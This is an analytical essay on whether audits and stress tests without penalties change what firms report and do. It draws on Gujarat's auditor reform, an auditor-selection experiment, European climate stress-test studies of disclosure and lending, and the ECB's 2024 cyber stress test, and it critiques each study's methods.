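Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else may have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after the colleges had recently rechecked the firms' work, perhaps because the firms realized that any plant could be checked.

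### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends on a few plants with extreme readings, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues had several reasons to believe the readings were genuine.

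The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts in pollution. These plants faced the greatest risk of a serious penalty once the auditors' reports became believable. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

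A non-binding pilot has no such penalties, so the Gujarat cleanup is weak evidence about whether firms would fix the problems a pilot finds. The improvement in reporting may be more likely to carry over, because it came from changing what auditors gained by telling the truth, and an authority can do that without penalizing firms. Firms in a pilot would also have less reason to press an auditor for a false result.

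The new rules did little about missing reports. The regulator could legally close a plant that filed no audit, yet roughly three plants in ten filed none in a given year. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule covered them. But Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit. Independent auditors can make reports more truthful, but a regulator still has to pursue firms that file none.

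Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that it produced $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that over a longer period the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

Under the Gujarat reform, plants no longer chose their auditors or paid them directly. In a newer laboratory experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés tried to separate these two changes. Some participants played auditors and others played firms, which were either good or bad. An auditor saw a batch of plates, some of them damaged, as imperfect evidence about a firm, and then reported the firm as good or bad. Firms earned a reward for a good report and paid a penalty for a bad one. The auditor's fee was always 60 tokens. In one version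 firms chose and paid the auditor, in another they only paid, and in a third they did neither.

Where firms could choose, they saw how often each auditor had given good reports in the past. One firm in each group picked first, and the auditor it passed over had to spend 50 tokens more on the audit. A wrong report, by contrast, carried only a 5% risk of a 25-token fine, an expected cost of 1.25 tokens. Let µ be the probability, given the evidence, that the firm is good. If the other auditors always give good reports, then the gain from giving a good report instead of a bad one is

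0.5 × 50 + 1.25 × (2µ − 1)

Even when the firm is certainly bad (µ = 0), this comes to 23.75 tokens, so an auditor who cared only about money would approve every firm. If firms can't choose, the first term disappears and the same auditor would report whichever type is more likely.

The participants were more honest than that, but they were still more lenient when firms could choose their auditor. Auditors gave good reports 74% of the time when firms chose and paid them, 60% when firms only paid them and 64% when firms did neither. In a second study, Pensamiento and Valdés halved the cost to auditors of being passed over. The overall rates were then 69%, 64% and 62%, differences that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer among firms that were more likely to be bad than good on the evidence. Auditors gave good reports to 42% of these firms when firms chose and paid them, against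 20% and 21% in the other two versions.

Auditors also estimated how likely the firm was to be good. Those working under the choice arrangement were not noticeably more optimistic, so they had not come to read the evidence more favorably. They gave good reports to firms they believed were probably bad. Pensamiento and Valdés think a sense of obligation to the firm played a part, and better training in weighing evidence would probably not have removed it. Firms also rewarded leniency. Auditors who had approved firms more than 80% of the time got the first firm's business in 65% of rounds, compared with 34–42% for stricter auditors.

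This is encouraging for schemes in which an authority picks the evaluator and the firm pays. An AI company that picks its own outside evaluators may keep the more harmful part of the arrangement even if it does not pay them, though the experiment did not test choice without payment. The participants were about 20 years old on average and played only six rounds. They also received their evidence free, so they could not skimp on measurement as the Gujarat auditors apparently did. When evidence is expensive to gather, the size of the fee matters as well as who pays it.

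Payment looks more harmful in records of real audits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. But the payment arrangements were not randomly assigned, and factories that paid may also have had a say in choosing the auditor.

### Independence and expertise

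One drawback of random assignment is that auditors new to a firm have more to learn about it. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that when this takes a long time, as with a large company's accounts, assignments may need to last longer than a year. Short and colleagues found evidence both for and against changing auditors. Auditors who had visited a factory before reported fewer violations, which could mean that they had grown lenient or that the factory had fixed its problems. But less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer.

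In 2011 Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' accounts and began assigning auditors at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used the reform's gradual introduction for a difference-in-differences comparison, and found that towns with randomly assigned auditors had larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the likely reason for the improvement is that the new auditors were less willing to help hide information and more willing to report bad outcomes. The improvement was largest where mayors had probably had the most influence over their auditors. It was also larger where the new auditors had more expertise, so an authority that assigns evaluators at random should choose from people who know the field.

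## European climate stress tests without capital consequences

The climate stress tests that European authorities ran between 2020 and 2022 resemble a supervisory pilot much more closely than laboratory games or factory audits do, because supervisors examined real banks and told them that a bad result would not directly raise their capital requirements. Only some banks took part, so researchers could compare what tested and untested banks disclosed, and whom they lent to, before and after the tests.

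The tests covered transition risk and physical risk. Transition risk is the risk that climate policy, new technology or changing tastes will leave carbon-intensive companies unable to repay their loans. For example, a cement maker might default if it faced a steep carbon tax. Physical risk comes from floods, heat and drought.

### What banks had to produce

The French supervisor, the ACPR, ran the first pilot from July 2020 to April 2021, with nine banking groups and 15 insurance groups. *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the banking groups held 85% of French banking assets. The banks estimated their losses under three scenarios for the price of carbon up to 2050, with borrowers divided into 55 sectors. They had to assume that their balance sheets stayed the same until 2025, but could project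 changes in their lending after that, which showed the supervisor how each bank planned to respond.

Banks could not fail the French pilot, and the ACPR did not publish their individual results. The ACPR described participation as voluntary, but Fuchs and colleagues concluded from conversations with policymakers that the nine banks had no real choice.

The Bank of England announced its climate stress test in 2019 and ran it in 2021. *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks* (Bischof, Giese and colleagues, 2025) groups it with the French and ECB exercises because their designs were similar. All of them made banks collect detailed data on their borrowers, used scenarios from the same international network of supervisors and looked up to 30 years ahead. The authorities published results only for the banking sector as a whole. British banks still had some reason to worry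 about capital, because the Bank of England planned a research conference on climate change and capital for late 2022, according to Natixis' *ECB climate stress test unveils shortcomings in climate risk management*.

The ECB's exercise was compulsory. According to the ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022), it had three modules:

- A questionnaire asked 104 banks how they tested themselves for climate risk.
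- The same banks reported how much income they earned from 22 high-emission industries, and the emissions of their largest corporate borrowers in each.
- A group of 41 more advanced banks also projected their losses from a sudden rise in the carbon price, three long-term climate policy paths, a flood, and a drought with a heatwave.

Each bank received a private assessment that compared it with its peers. Alvarez & Marsal's *ECB Climate Stress Test 2022* (2022), a consultancy's summary, reports that one bank scored green, 36 yellow, 53 amber and 14 red. So the exercise gave the supervisor a good deal of unflattering information. But admitting to a poor climate model did a bank fairly little harm in 2022, because most other banks had one too.

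The US Federal Reserve followed in 2023 with a pilot for six of the country's largest banks. It also ruled out capital consequences and published no individual results. The banks reported large gaps in their data and models, and many relied on outside vendors to fill them.

### Estimates in place of data

The 41 banks in the ECB's third module projected combined losses of about €70 billion. The ECB warned that this significantly understated the risk. The scenarios included no recession and covered only about a third of the banks' total loans and investments. The banks' models captured climate effects crudely, and in many cases the projected credit risk barely responded to the climate shock. The ECB also made no corrections of its own to the banks' figures, and it checked them less intrusively than in an ordinary stress test.

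Most banks relied heavily on proxies for emissions and for the energy efficiency of the homes they had financed. A proxy is an estimate used in place of actual data about the borrower, such as an industry average for a company whose own emissions the bank doesn't know. Banks used proxies most often for Scope 3 emissions, which come from sources outside a company's control, such as its suppliers and customers. Different banks used different methods and data vendors, so they sometimes reported different emissions for the same company.

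Banks were only partly to blame for this, because Europe had no common rules yet on how companies should disclose their emissions. Fuchs and colleagues explain that the ACPR had to concentrate on transition risk in the French pilot because data were missing on where borrowers' production sites and financed properties were located.

A pilot can make a question compulsory, but a firm that can answer with a proxy, such as an industry average, doesn't have to find out anything about its own customers. An authority that wants firms to measure something new therefore needs to ask how they got each number. The ECB could do this because it asked for the emissions of named borrowers and could compare different banks' answers about the same borrower.

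### What tested banks told the public

None of these exercises required banks to publish their own results. Bischof and colleagues asked whether banks nevertheless disclosed more about climate risk after taking part. They found usable documents for 230 of the 250 largest listed banks in Europe, and 55 of those 230 had taken part in at least one test. They checked each bank's annual, sustainability and regulatory reports from 2017 to 2022 for 35 items, scoring each as present or absent. The items came from the ECB's 2020 guide on how it expected banks to manage and disclose climate risk.

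Before the tests, the tested banks disclosed 7.6 of the 35 items on average. Afterwards they disclosed about 12 more, an increase of 160%. Untested banks added about six over the same period, so the estimated effect is the other six:

(0.173 + 0.175) × 35 = 12.2 items

The score rose by 0.173 in both groups and by a further 0.175 at tested banks. The 12-item figure therefore overstates the tests' effect by a factor of two.

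The estimate holds up fairly well. Tested and untested banks had followed similar trends before the tests, and the gap opened in the year authorities announced them. When Bischof and colleagues compared tested banks only with untested banks in the same countries, the effect was still about 5.5 items.

About half of the tested banks accounted for the whole effect, while the rest increased their disclosure no faster than untested banks. But Bischof and colleagues sorted the banks by how much their disclosure had changed, which could produce such a split even if the test affected every bank equally. If a test led every bank to add six items, but unrelated events raised or lowered each bank's total by up to six, the half with the larger increases would average about nine and the other half about three. With more random variation, the lower half could appear unaffected by the test.

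The better evidence comes from banks' characteristics before the tests. Disclosure rose more at banks that already published long environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, had a board ESG committee or had high ESG ratings. It also rose more at banks whose borrowers emitted more and at banks where climate had come up more in earnings calls. In a revised version of the paper, Bischof, Giese and colleagues (2026) add that disclosure rose more where commercial databases already covered more of a bank's borrowers.

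Some of these characteristics suggest willingness to disclose, and the last one suggests low cost. A supervisor would want to know which matters more. Supplying data or requiring borrowers to report it can help if banks stay quiet because data are expensive, but it won't change much if the reason is that nobody is pressing them to disclose. The study can't separate the two explanations, since a bank with a long sustainability report has probably also paid for the data behind it.

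### What a count of items leaves out

Bischof and colleagues list how often banks disclosed each item at the start and end of the period. Some of the results are below.

| Item | Tested banks, 2017 | Tested banks, 2022 | Untested banks, 2017 | Untested banks, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board's oversight of climate risk | 40% | 93% | 19% | 61% |
| Emissions from the bank's own operations and energy use | 60% | 93% | 36% | 69% |
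| Emissions of the companies it finances | 0% | 71% | 1% | 32% |
| Use of climate scenario analysis | 7% | 89% | 2% | 30% |
| Results of that analysis | 0% | 55% | 0% | 17% |
| Use of internal climate stress tests | 2% | 76% | 0% | 16% |
| Results of those stress tests | 0% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| Outside audit of the climate section | 25% | 47% | 6% | 18% |

By 2022, three-quarters of tested banks reported running internal climate stress tests, but only a quarter published any results. The ratio was almost the same among untested banks, where 16% reported running tests and 5% published results. The supervisory exercises seem to have led many more banks to run tests and mention them, but to have made banks that ran tests little or no more likely to publish the results.

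By the unravelling argument, these banks should have published their results, since they had already told readers that they ran the tests. Perhaps readers weren't skeptical enough about the missing results, as in the laboratory games. The banks may also have thought their early results were too crude to publish, which would be a fair reason given what the ECB found.

The score also doesn't measure whether a disclosure is accurate. The first item gives a point for any information on whether climate risk matters for a bank's loans, including a statement that it doesn't. A bank that badly underestimates its borrowers' emissions gets the same point as one that measures them well. Some items also overlap, so a bank that describes how the transition could affect its strategy gets one point, and a second point if that description covers the short term. Bischof and colleagues' coding closely matched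 that of their assistants, but this only shows that the items appeared in the reports.

Banks disclosed what the supervisor had listed. A published template is therefore a powerful tool, because every bank can see what a good report contains and the reports are easier to compare. But a high score may show only that a bank had read the guide. The score would not reflect a risk that the ECB left off its list, and banks would have had less reason to write about that risk.

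In slides released with the 2022 results, the ECB noted that all the banks it supervised directly would soon face new binding disclosure requirements, some of them close to the measures in the test's second module. Some of the 2022 disclosures may therefore have been early compliance with these requirements. That can't account for the whole effect, since the gap between tested and untested banks had already appeared by 2020.

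### Three studies of lending

Banks can embellish a report more easily than their lending, so lending better shows whether they took the exercises seriously. Fuchs and colleagues examined lending after the French pilot. Two later studies, *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* (Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, 2025) and *Stress Testing European Banks’ Transition Risk and Lending Behavior* (de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner, 2026), examined it after the ECB's test. All three used difference-in-differences methods.

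The price in these studies is the loan's spread, the amount by which its interest rate exceeds a benchmark. Economists measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

| | Fuchs and colleagues | Gschossmann and colleagues | de Bandt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | French pilot, 2020–21 | ECB test, 2022 | ECB test, 2022, with adjustments for the French pilot |
| Data | 1,673 large loans to French companies, 2015–2023 | Individual loans in the euro area | More than 2 million observations on new loans in the euro area |
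| Comparison group | French and foreign banks outside the pilot | Banks outside the test | Smaller banks under national supervisors |
| Finding for carbon-intensive borrowers | 38% more credit, at spreads about 16 basis points higher | Less credit, but only from the banks that did best in the test | Almost no average change in pricing, but about 10 basis points more for new borrowers |

Fuchs and colleagues studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one large company together. They compared lending to companies with emissions above and below the median, by participating and non-participating banks, before and after the pilot began. Participating banks became 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to give high emitters a green loan, such as one whose interest rate depends on meeting an environmental target. Only about 10% of all loans in the sample were green, so this is a large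 increase.

Fuchs and colleagues argue that the pilot taught banks to take a longer view and help polluting customers change. High emitters that borrowed from participating banks were 49 percentage points more likely to set a target for cutting emissions, and they got 15 percentage points more of their energy from renewable sources. But their emissions showed little or no sign of slowing. Setting targets is easy, so a skeptic could conclude that the banks lent more to polluters and got better commitments on paper in return. Three years may also be too short to judge.

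Gschossmann and colleagues found that banks in the ECB test cut their credit to high-emission industries compared with banks outside the test. Smaller borrowers lost more credit than large ones. Only the banks that performed best in the test made significant cuts.

De Bandt and colleagues measured how much a bank's spreads rise with a borrower's emissions relative to its size, and whether the stress test increased that effect. On average, the effect hardly changed, but breaking down the result showed two changes that nearly canceled out. Among existing customers, tested banks shifted new lending away from the more carbon-intensive ones. They also charged more for carbon intensity when a customer joined or left.

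The first change lowered the measured price of carbon, which can happen even when a bank hasn't changed what it charges any existing customer. Suppose a bank charges one polluting customer 30 basis points extra and another 10, an average of 20. If it stops lending to the first, the average falls to 10. If it also raises the extra charge for new polluting customers from 20 to 30, and there are as many of them as remaining existing ones, the overall average stays at 20 and hides both changes.

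The increase for new borrowers is small. A borrower one standard deviation more carbon-intensive than another pays an extra ten basis points, or €1,000 a year on a €1 million loan. By comparison, de Bandt and colleagues cite an earlier review in which most studies put the effect of a transition-risk shock at 25 to 50 basis points. The shift away from polluting customers is less certain than the pricing result. When de Bandt and colleagues accounted for French banks' earlier climate exercise, the shift fell to about zero, while the higher prices for new and departing customers remained, though smaller.

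### Why the lending results differ

The studies disagree partly because their borrowers differ. The loans in the French study averaged about $600 million. A company that borrows on this scale can employ people to write a transition plan and negotiate a loan around it. A small metalworking firm usually can't, and its bank may find it simpler to lend to somebody else. The same bank could therefore lend more to large polluters and less to small ones, which would fit both the French result and Gschossmann and colleagues' finding that small borrowers lost most.

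The studies also measured different things. Banks don't set a price on loans they turn down, so a study of prices on new loans can show little change while total credit to polluters falls. The results of Gschossmann and colleagues are therefore easier to reconcile with those of de Bandt and colleagues than they first appear.

The two studies also measured emissions differently. Fuchs and colleagues sorted companies by total emissions, which tend to be higher at large companies. When they used emissions relative to assets instead, the estimated increase in lending fell from 38% to 17%. De Bandt and colleagues had to estimate emissions from each firm's country, industry, size and year, so two steelmakers of similar size in the same country would get the same figure even if one was much cleaner. If a bank learned from the stress test to tell them apart, and began charging the cleaner one less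 and the other more, De Bandt and colleagues could miss the change entirely.

Each result is relative to a comparison group. Fuchs and colleagues report that banks outside the French pilot reduced their credit to high emitters. Some of the 38% may therefore reflect those banks lending less, perhaps because they had less information, rather than participating banks lending more than before.

These differences explain much of the disagreement between the studies, but probably not all of it. The French and ECB exercises used similar scenarios and covered some of the same banks, yet one study found more lending to high emitters and another found less. Nobody has yet run all three methods on the same loans, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

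### Selection and other climate policies

Banks that were already changing their lending may have been more likely to join the French pilot. Fuchs and colleagues tried to rule this out with a statistical model of which banks took part. Such a model needs a factor that affects joining but doesn't otherwise affect lending. They used whether a bank had signed the UN Principles for Responsible Banking, a voluntary sustainability pledge, and found no sign of a selection problem. But the lending response was significant only among signatories, which makes it hard to argue that signing has no other connection to lending.

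The ECB's test was compulsory for the banks in its scope, so volunteering doesn't bias the comparison, but bank size might. The ECB directly supervises "significant" banks, mostly large ones, and leaves the others to national authorities. Large banks face more pressure from investors and campaigners, and may have changed their lending for that reason. De Bandt and colleagues reply that the dividing line depends partly on how countries organize their banks. German savings banks fall below it, for example, while French savings banks belong to a large group that falls above it. This reduces the problem, but the two groups still differ.

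A more serious problem is that many other climate measures of the time also concentrated on significant banks. In early 2021 the ECB asked significant banks to assess themselves against its climate guide. That September it sent them individual feedback letters, some with specific requirements. It published the method for the stress test a month later, and in 2022 it ran a separate review of how banks managed climate risk. A bank that changed its lending in 2022 could have been reacting to any of these. Comparing banks within the same country doesn't solve this, because significant banks in every country got more attention than the rest.

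De Bandt and colleagues controlled for these measures and argue that the stress test stood out because it made banks calculate losses for particular borrowers and attracted so much publicity. This is less convincing given their own finding that the 41 banks that had to project losses showed no clearly larger response than those that only completed the questionnaire and reported data. The ECB had picked the more advanced banks for the loss projections, which should, if anything, have exaggerated the difference. The result fits better with an effect from supervisory attention in general, which the ECB's cyber test isolates more cleanly.

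Economic events may have mattered too. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed up energy prices, which hurt many carbon-intensive companies, and the ECB began raising interest rates the month it published its test results. Research that de Bandt and colleagues cite found that banks add more to high emitters' interest rates when monetary policy is tight. These events affected both tested and untested banks, but they would bias the comparison if large banks reacted more strongly. Fuchs and colleagues got similar results after dropping 2022 and 2023 from their data, so the war and the ECB test are unlikely to explain their findings.

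Europe's climate supervision as a whole, including its prominent stress tests, seems to have changed some banks' lending. How much the tests achieved alone is still uncertain.

### Whom a soft exercise moves

The studies disagree on whether banks lent more or less to polluters, but they largely agree on which banks changed.

| Study | Banks that responded most |
|---|---|
| Bischof and colleagues, on disclosure | Banks with longer ESG reports, ESG board committees and higher ESG ratings before the tests |
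| Fuchs and colleagues, on lending | Banks that had already signed the UN principles, and banks with more institutional investors |
| Gschossmann and colleagues, on lending | Banks that performed best in the ECB test |

De Bandt and colleagues describe another study, by Aiello (2024), in which banks with climate commitments shifted more credit toward cleaner firms, though they did not sort banks by commitment themselves. Some of these banks might have done so anyway. Still, the pattern holds across several datasets and two quite different exercises, and it makes sense. A test without penalties gives a bank information and some of its supervisor's attention, which are useful to a bank with a climate team and investors who ask questions. A bank without such a team or such investors can fill in the forms with industry averages and carry on as before.

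Bischof and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on whether banks that disclosed more about climate risk also did more about it. They followed about 66,000 mostly private companies that borrowed from the banks in their sample and found no average effect of the tests on borrowing. Among customers of tested banks, however, long-term loans to the most carbon-intensive third of companies fell by around 10%. The fall was mainly at banks that had greatly increased their climate risk disclosure, and those banks also improved on measures of the emissions they financed. This is some reassurance that the disclosures were not just for show.

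This evidence is limited because Bischof and colleagues could not see individual loans and had to infer them from companies' accounts. More than 62,000 of the companies had a relationship with a tested bank, which left few for comparison. The shift toward shorter loans also seems to have started the year before the announcement. Bischof and colleagues suggest that banks anticipated the tests, but the committed banks may have been changing anyway.

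By contrast, the less committed banks made more long-term loans, and their ESG ratings fell. Bischof and colleagues suspect that some polluting companies moved from committed lenders to these banks and to others outside the tests, and they call the net benefit ambiguous. Binding rules can also shift lending to other banks. De Bandt and colleagues cite research on Brazil, where large banks lent less to environmentally exposed sectors after the country introduced environmental capital requirements. Smaller banks made up part of the difference, and the sectors' emissions did not change significantly.

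An average across all participants can therefore hide a real response by half the firms, or make the whole industry appear to be improving when the weakest firms haven't improved. Supervisors usually worry most about the weakest firms, and the ECB eventually dealt with them by other means. When its 2022 review found substantial deficiencies, it gave banks individual deadlines running to the end of 2024. It also warned that persistent failure to meet its expectations could lead to periodic fines, and it has since imposed them on a bank.

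## The European Central Bank's 2024 cyber stress test

The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test is the clearest natural experiment so far on the effect of supervisory scrutiny, because banks had to answer to their supervisor in detail but faced no pass mark, automatic capital penalty or publication of their individual results. The effects of Europe's climate stress tests are harder to separate from those of other climate measures.

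### What the banks had to do

In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attacker had damaged the databases of the bank's core systems. The ECB wanted to see whether the bank could activate its crisis plans, inform customers and police, keep important services running and restore its data from backups.

Andrea Enria, then the ECB's chief bank supervisor, revealed plans for the test in a newspaper interview in March 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *European Central Bank to Test Cyber Resilience of Banks* (2023). The ECB shared a draft method and an outline of the scenario that July, and launched the test in January 2024. Banks learned the full scenario only a week before it began, according to the consultancy KPMG's *Latest developments in cyber security* (2024). The 395 questions took a typical bank hundreds of hours, and the ECB allowed just two days for follow-up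 answers, which left banks little time to polish them.

In March and April 2024, inspectors visited the 28 banks chosen for the live recovery trial. For the other 81, supervisors relied on written answers and documents. The 28 included all the globally important banks based in the countries the ECB supervises, so they were not a random sample.

Each bank got private feedback in July 2024. The public summary said that banks had response and recovery plans but could improve them. Bloomberg had reported days earlier that several banks showed material weaknesses, according to Claims Journal (2024).

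### Why scrutiny might raise spending

Abidi and colleagues start from the idea that one bank's defenses also protect others, because an attack can spread between connected banks. In their model, a bank that puts in effort e receives

payoff = b × (total effort of all banks) − e² ÷ 2θ

Here b is each bank's gain from a unit of effort by any bank in the system, and θ is higher for banks that can build defenses cheaply. A bank that considers only its own payoff chooses effort e = bθ. With N banks, the best effort level for the whole system is N times as high, because every bank benefits from each unit.

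The supervisor then sets a benchmark, and a bank below it loses R for each unit of shortfall. Suppose b is 1, and θ is 2 for one bank and 6 for another, so they choose efforts of 2 and 6. If the benchmark is 4, the stronger bank changes nothing. The weaker one raises its effort to 4 if R is at least 1, but only to 3 if R is 0.5.

The model therefore predicts that spending will rise only at banks below the benchmark. Abidi and colleagues assume that R is large enough to make those banks spend more, but the model doesn't explain why it would be. They describe R as a mixture of intense follow-up and higher borrowing costs once lenders notice the weakness. But lenders couldn't see the results of this test, so follow-up would have to account for most of R.

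### Measuring the response

The study uses 96 banks' answers to the ECB's yearly questionnaire on information technology (IT), which asks how much they spend on IT security. Abidi and colleagues first predicted each bank's spending from characteristics such as its finances, staffing, past attacks and the age and complexity of its systems. They then averaged the difference between actual and predicted spending over 2020 and 2021, and called the half of banks that spent least relative to the prediction "laggards". Finally, they compared how spending changed at laggards and at the other banks after the March 2023 announcement.

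Spending rose by about 45% across all banks. This before-and-after figure is adjusted for banks' characteristics, but it still includes the effects of inflation and growing concern about attacks. The difference-in-differences estimate is that laggards increased spending by 81% relative to other banks. The study's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 200%.

The 81% is the difference between two groups of banks that both took the test. The study has no untested banks, so it cannot show what would have happened without the exercise.

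The table gives simple averages. The first, fourth and fifth rows set the other banks' 2019–2021 average at 100, because the ECB keeps the actual figures confidential.

| | Laggards, 2019–21 | Laggards, 2023–24 | Other banks, 2019–21 | Other banks, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT security spending | 53 | 105 | 100 | 115 |
| Security as a share of IT running costs | 5.5% | 9.2% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
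| Security as a share of all operating costs | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Time to detect an incident | 115 | 128 | 100 | 74 |
| Time to recover from an incident | 67 | 94 | 100 | 156 |

Before the announcement, laggards spent less but were not measurably worse at detecting attacks or recovering from them. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Some laggards may have been underinvesting, as Abidi and colleagues believe, while others may have been spending more efficiently.

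### Would laggards have caught up anyway?

Groups chosen for unusually low figures tend to have figures closer to normal later, whatever happens in between. A bank might postpone a security project in 2020 and pay for it in 2023. According to the ECB's *Annual report on the outcome of the 2020 SREP IT Risk Questionnaire* (2021), banks expected their total IT budgets to fall slightly in 2020, from about €58 billion to €55 billion, and then the pandemic disrupted their plans.

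The table is consistent with some rebound of this kind. In the model, strong banks stay at their existing level and weak ones rise to a benchmark below it. The other banks' security spending fell in the data as a share of IT running costs, and both groups ended at 9.2%. A few extreme figures in the early years may have exaggerated this convergence.

Abidi and colleagues also found that spending growth in the lowest quarter of banks was 5.7 times that in the highest, while the two middle quarters hardly differed. They conclude that the banks furthest behind responded most. But the most extreme figures also have the most room to rebound, and a 5.7-fold difference is surprisingly large for an exercise with no penalties.

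Abidi and colleagues' main defense is that laggards and other banks showed no significant difference in trend before the announcement. This makes it less likely that laggards were already catching up steadily between 2019 and 2021, but it is weaker evidence against a rebound from temporarily low spending. They used 2020 and 2021 to pick the laggards, so spending could have been temporarily low in both years, and comparing the two would not reveal that. If the low spending was temporary, laggards should have looked better in 2019, the only year not used to pick them. The study found no significant sign of that, but one noisy year is not enough to rule out a rebound.

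The study also leaves out 2022. Banks reported that year's figures in early 2023, some before the ECB announced the stress test and some after, and Abidi and colleagues worried that the announcement had affected the reports. But banks had already spent the money by then, so the 2022 data, even with some reporting problems, would help show whether laggards had begun to catch up before the announcement.

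The method for choosing laggards raises two further doubts. First, the equation as written by Abidi and colleagues includes a separate constant for each bank, which absorbs any permanent difference between banks. A bank that spent 10, 7 and 7 in successive years would therefore look like a laggard, while one that spent 3 every year would not. Second, the actual laggards spent less on average over the whole early period, which is hard to reconcile with the equation.

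Abidi and colleagues write that they fitted the equation to 2019–2021 alone. For 96 banks this gives at most 288 yearly observations, but they report 464, close to the 475 in their full dataset. The 464 may be an error in the table. If the later years did enter the calculation, a bank whose spending jumped in 2023 would be more likely to count as a laggard in 2020–21, and the method would partly create the result. In a policy brief, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues say that they used only earlier data and that the label is therefore "immune" to this criticism. Even if they did, the laggards' spending may have rebounded on its own.

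Another possible explanation is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks to manage cyber risk continuously and has applied since 17 January 2025. In *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats*, an account of the test, the ECB supervisor Tuominen (2024) expected DORA to make banks "step up their efforts". Banks had to prepare in 2023 and 2024, and those that had spent the least probably had the most to do. Abidi and colleagues write that they know of no institutional mechanism likely to have affected laggards differently, but they don't discuss DORA.

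### Did closer follow-up make the difference?

Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *Can Supervisory Scrutiny Discipline Cyber Risk?*, reply that industry-wide trends can't easily explain why laggards under closer supervision responded more. They counted a bank as highly scrutinized if supervisors found more or worse weaknesses than at the median bank, or raised more queries about the quality of its data. Among highly scrutinized banks, laggards increased spending by 90% relative to the others. Among the rest, the relative increase was 21% and not statistically significant.

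This is the study's most direct evidence for the scrutiny channel, but fragile evidence. Given the standard errors, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. It also nearly disappears when Abidi and colleagues sort banks only by the severity of the weaknesses found: the relative increase is then 96% at banks with severe findings and 80% at the others, though the second estimate is too imprecise to be significant.

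The contrast in the combined measure must therefore come largely from about 15 banks that received many data queries but no severe findings. Those banks may have responded to supervisors' doubts about their data by spending more on security. They may also have recorded their existing spending more fully, which would have raised the reported figure without improving security.

Timing is also a problem. Supervisors raised these findings and queries between January and July 2024, but the spending gap had already opened in 2023. A bank that knew its systems were weak might have started spending early because it expected a difficult examination, but it might also have spent more because of the weaknesses themselves.

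Comparing the 28 banks that inspectors visited with the 81 they did not would be closer to the ideal test of scrutiny. Abidi and colleagues decided against this comparison because the ECB had chosen the 28 partly for their importance. An authority that wants to learn whether visits work could assign some visits at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors.

Scrutiny may also work by informing banks rather than threatening them. Tuominen hoped the results would help banks' IT experts make the case for investment to their colleagues. A critical letter from the ECB can do a lot to help a security manager whose requests for money have been unsuccessful.

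### A test with possible consequences

When it launched the exercise, the ECB (2024) gave an assurance only that the results would not affect Pillar 2 guidance. Reuters' report of the results, in The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024), stated that the exercise "would not affect capital requirements", but the findings still went into the yearly review. Abidi and colleagues call this link to the review the "primary enforcement mechanism" and write that it made the exercise a credible threat.

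This is hard to reconcile with the claim in their policy brief that capital can't plausibly explain the response. Banks may have spent more because they disliked being examined, or because they feared a higher capital requirement a year later. Research on the 2016 EU-wide stress test faced a stronger form of the same difficulty. An agency that can't raise requirements later should not expect the same response.

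### Spending and truthful answers

The study measures reported spending, not whether banks answered the 395 questions truthfully, so a bank could double its security budget and still exaggerate how quickly it can recover. The extra money also did not clearly improve performance. Laggards reported fewer significant attacks relative to other banks, but this could mean better defenses or less reporting. In November 2025, the ECB (2025) still expected banks to do more to fix known cyber weaknesses.

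Recovery times, which the test examined, rose by nearly half on average. Abidi and colleagues attribute this to more sophisticated attacks, but the increase could also reflect more honest measurement by banks. KPMG found that some banks' planned recovery times differed from what they could achieve, and concluded that only testing can show whether policies that banks rate highly work.

The ECB has long had reason to doubt how banks rate themselves. In its yearly questionnaire, banks rate 35 aspects of their IT controls from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The ECB's *Annual report on the outcome of the SREP IT Risk Questionnaire*, on self-assessments from early 2019, found that banks had rated themselves too optimistically in some areas but had become more cautious, mainly in areas that supervisors were watching closely. The scores the ECB published in 2021 worsened by 0.3 to 0.4 points in all ten categories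 of control, and the ECB suggested that banks had simply understood the questions better. These later scores therefore don't support the inference from the earlier report that scrutiny makes banks more candid.

Inspections provide a firmer check than self-assessments. Banks' self-assessments in early 2023 raised no red flags, according to the ECB's *IT and cybersecurity* (2023). But in 22 inspections between 2020 and 2023, supervisors found cybersecurity problems "more severe and widespread than expected". Many banks had not fully tested whether they could recover from their backups. The ECB considered the two sources broadly consistent because both showed a need for improvement, and the inspected banks may not have been typical. Still, a supervisor with only the self-assessments would have underestimated how serious the problems were.

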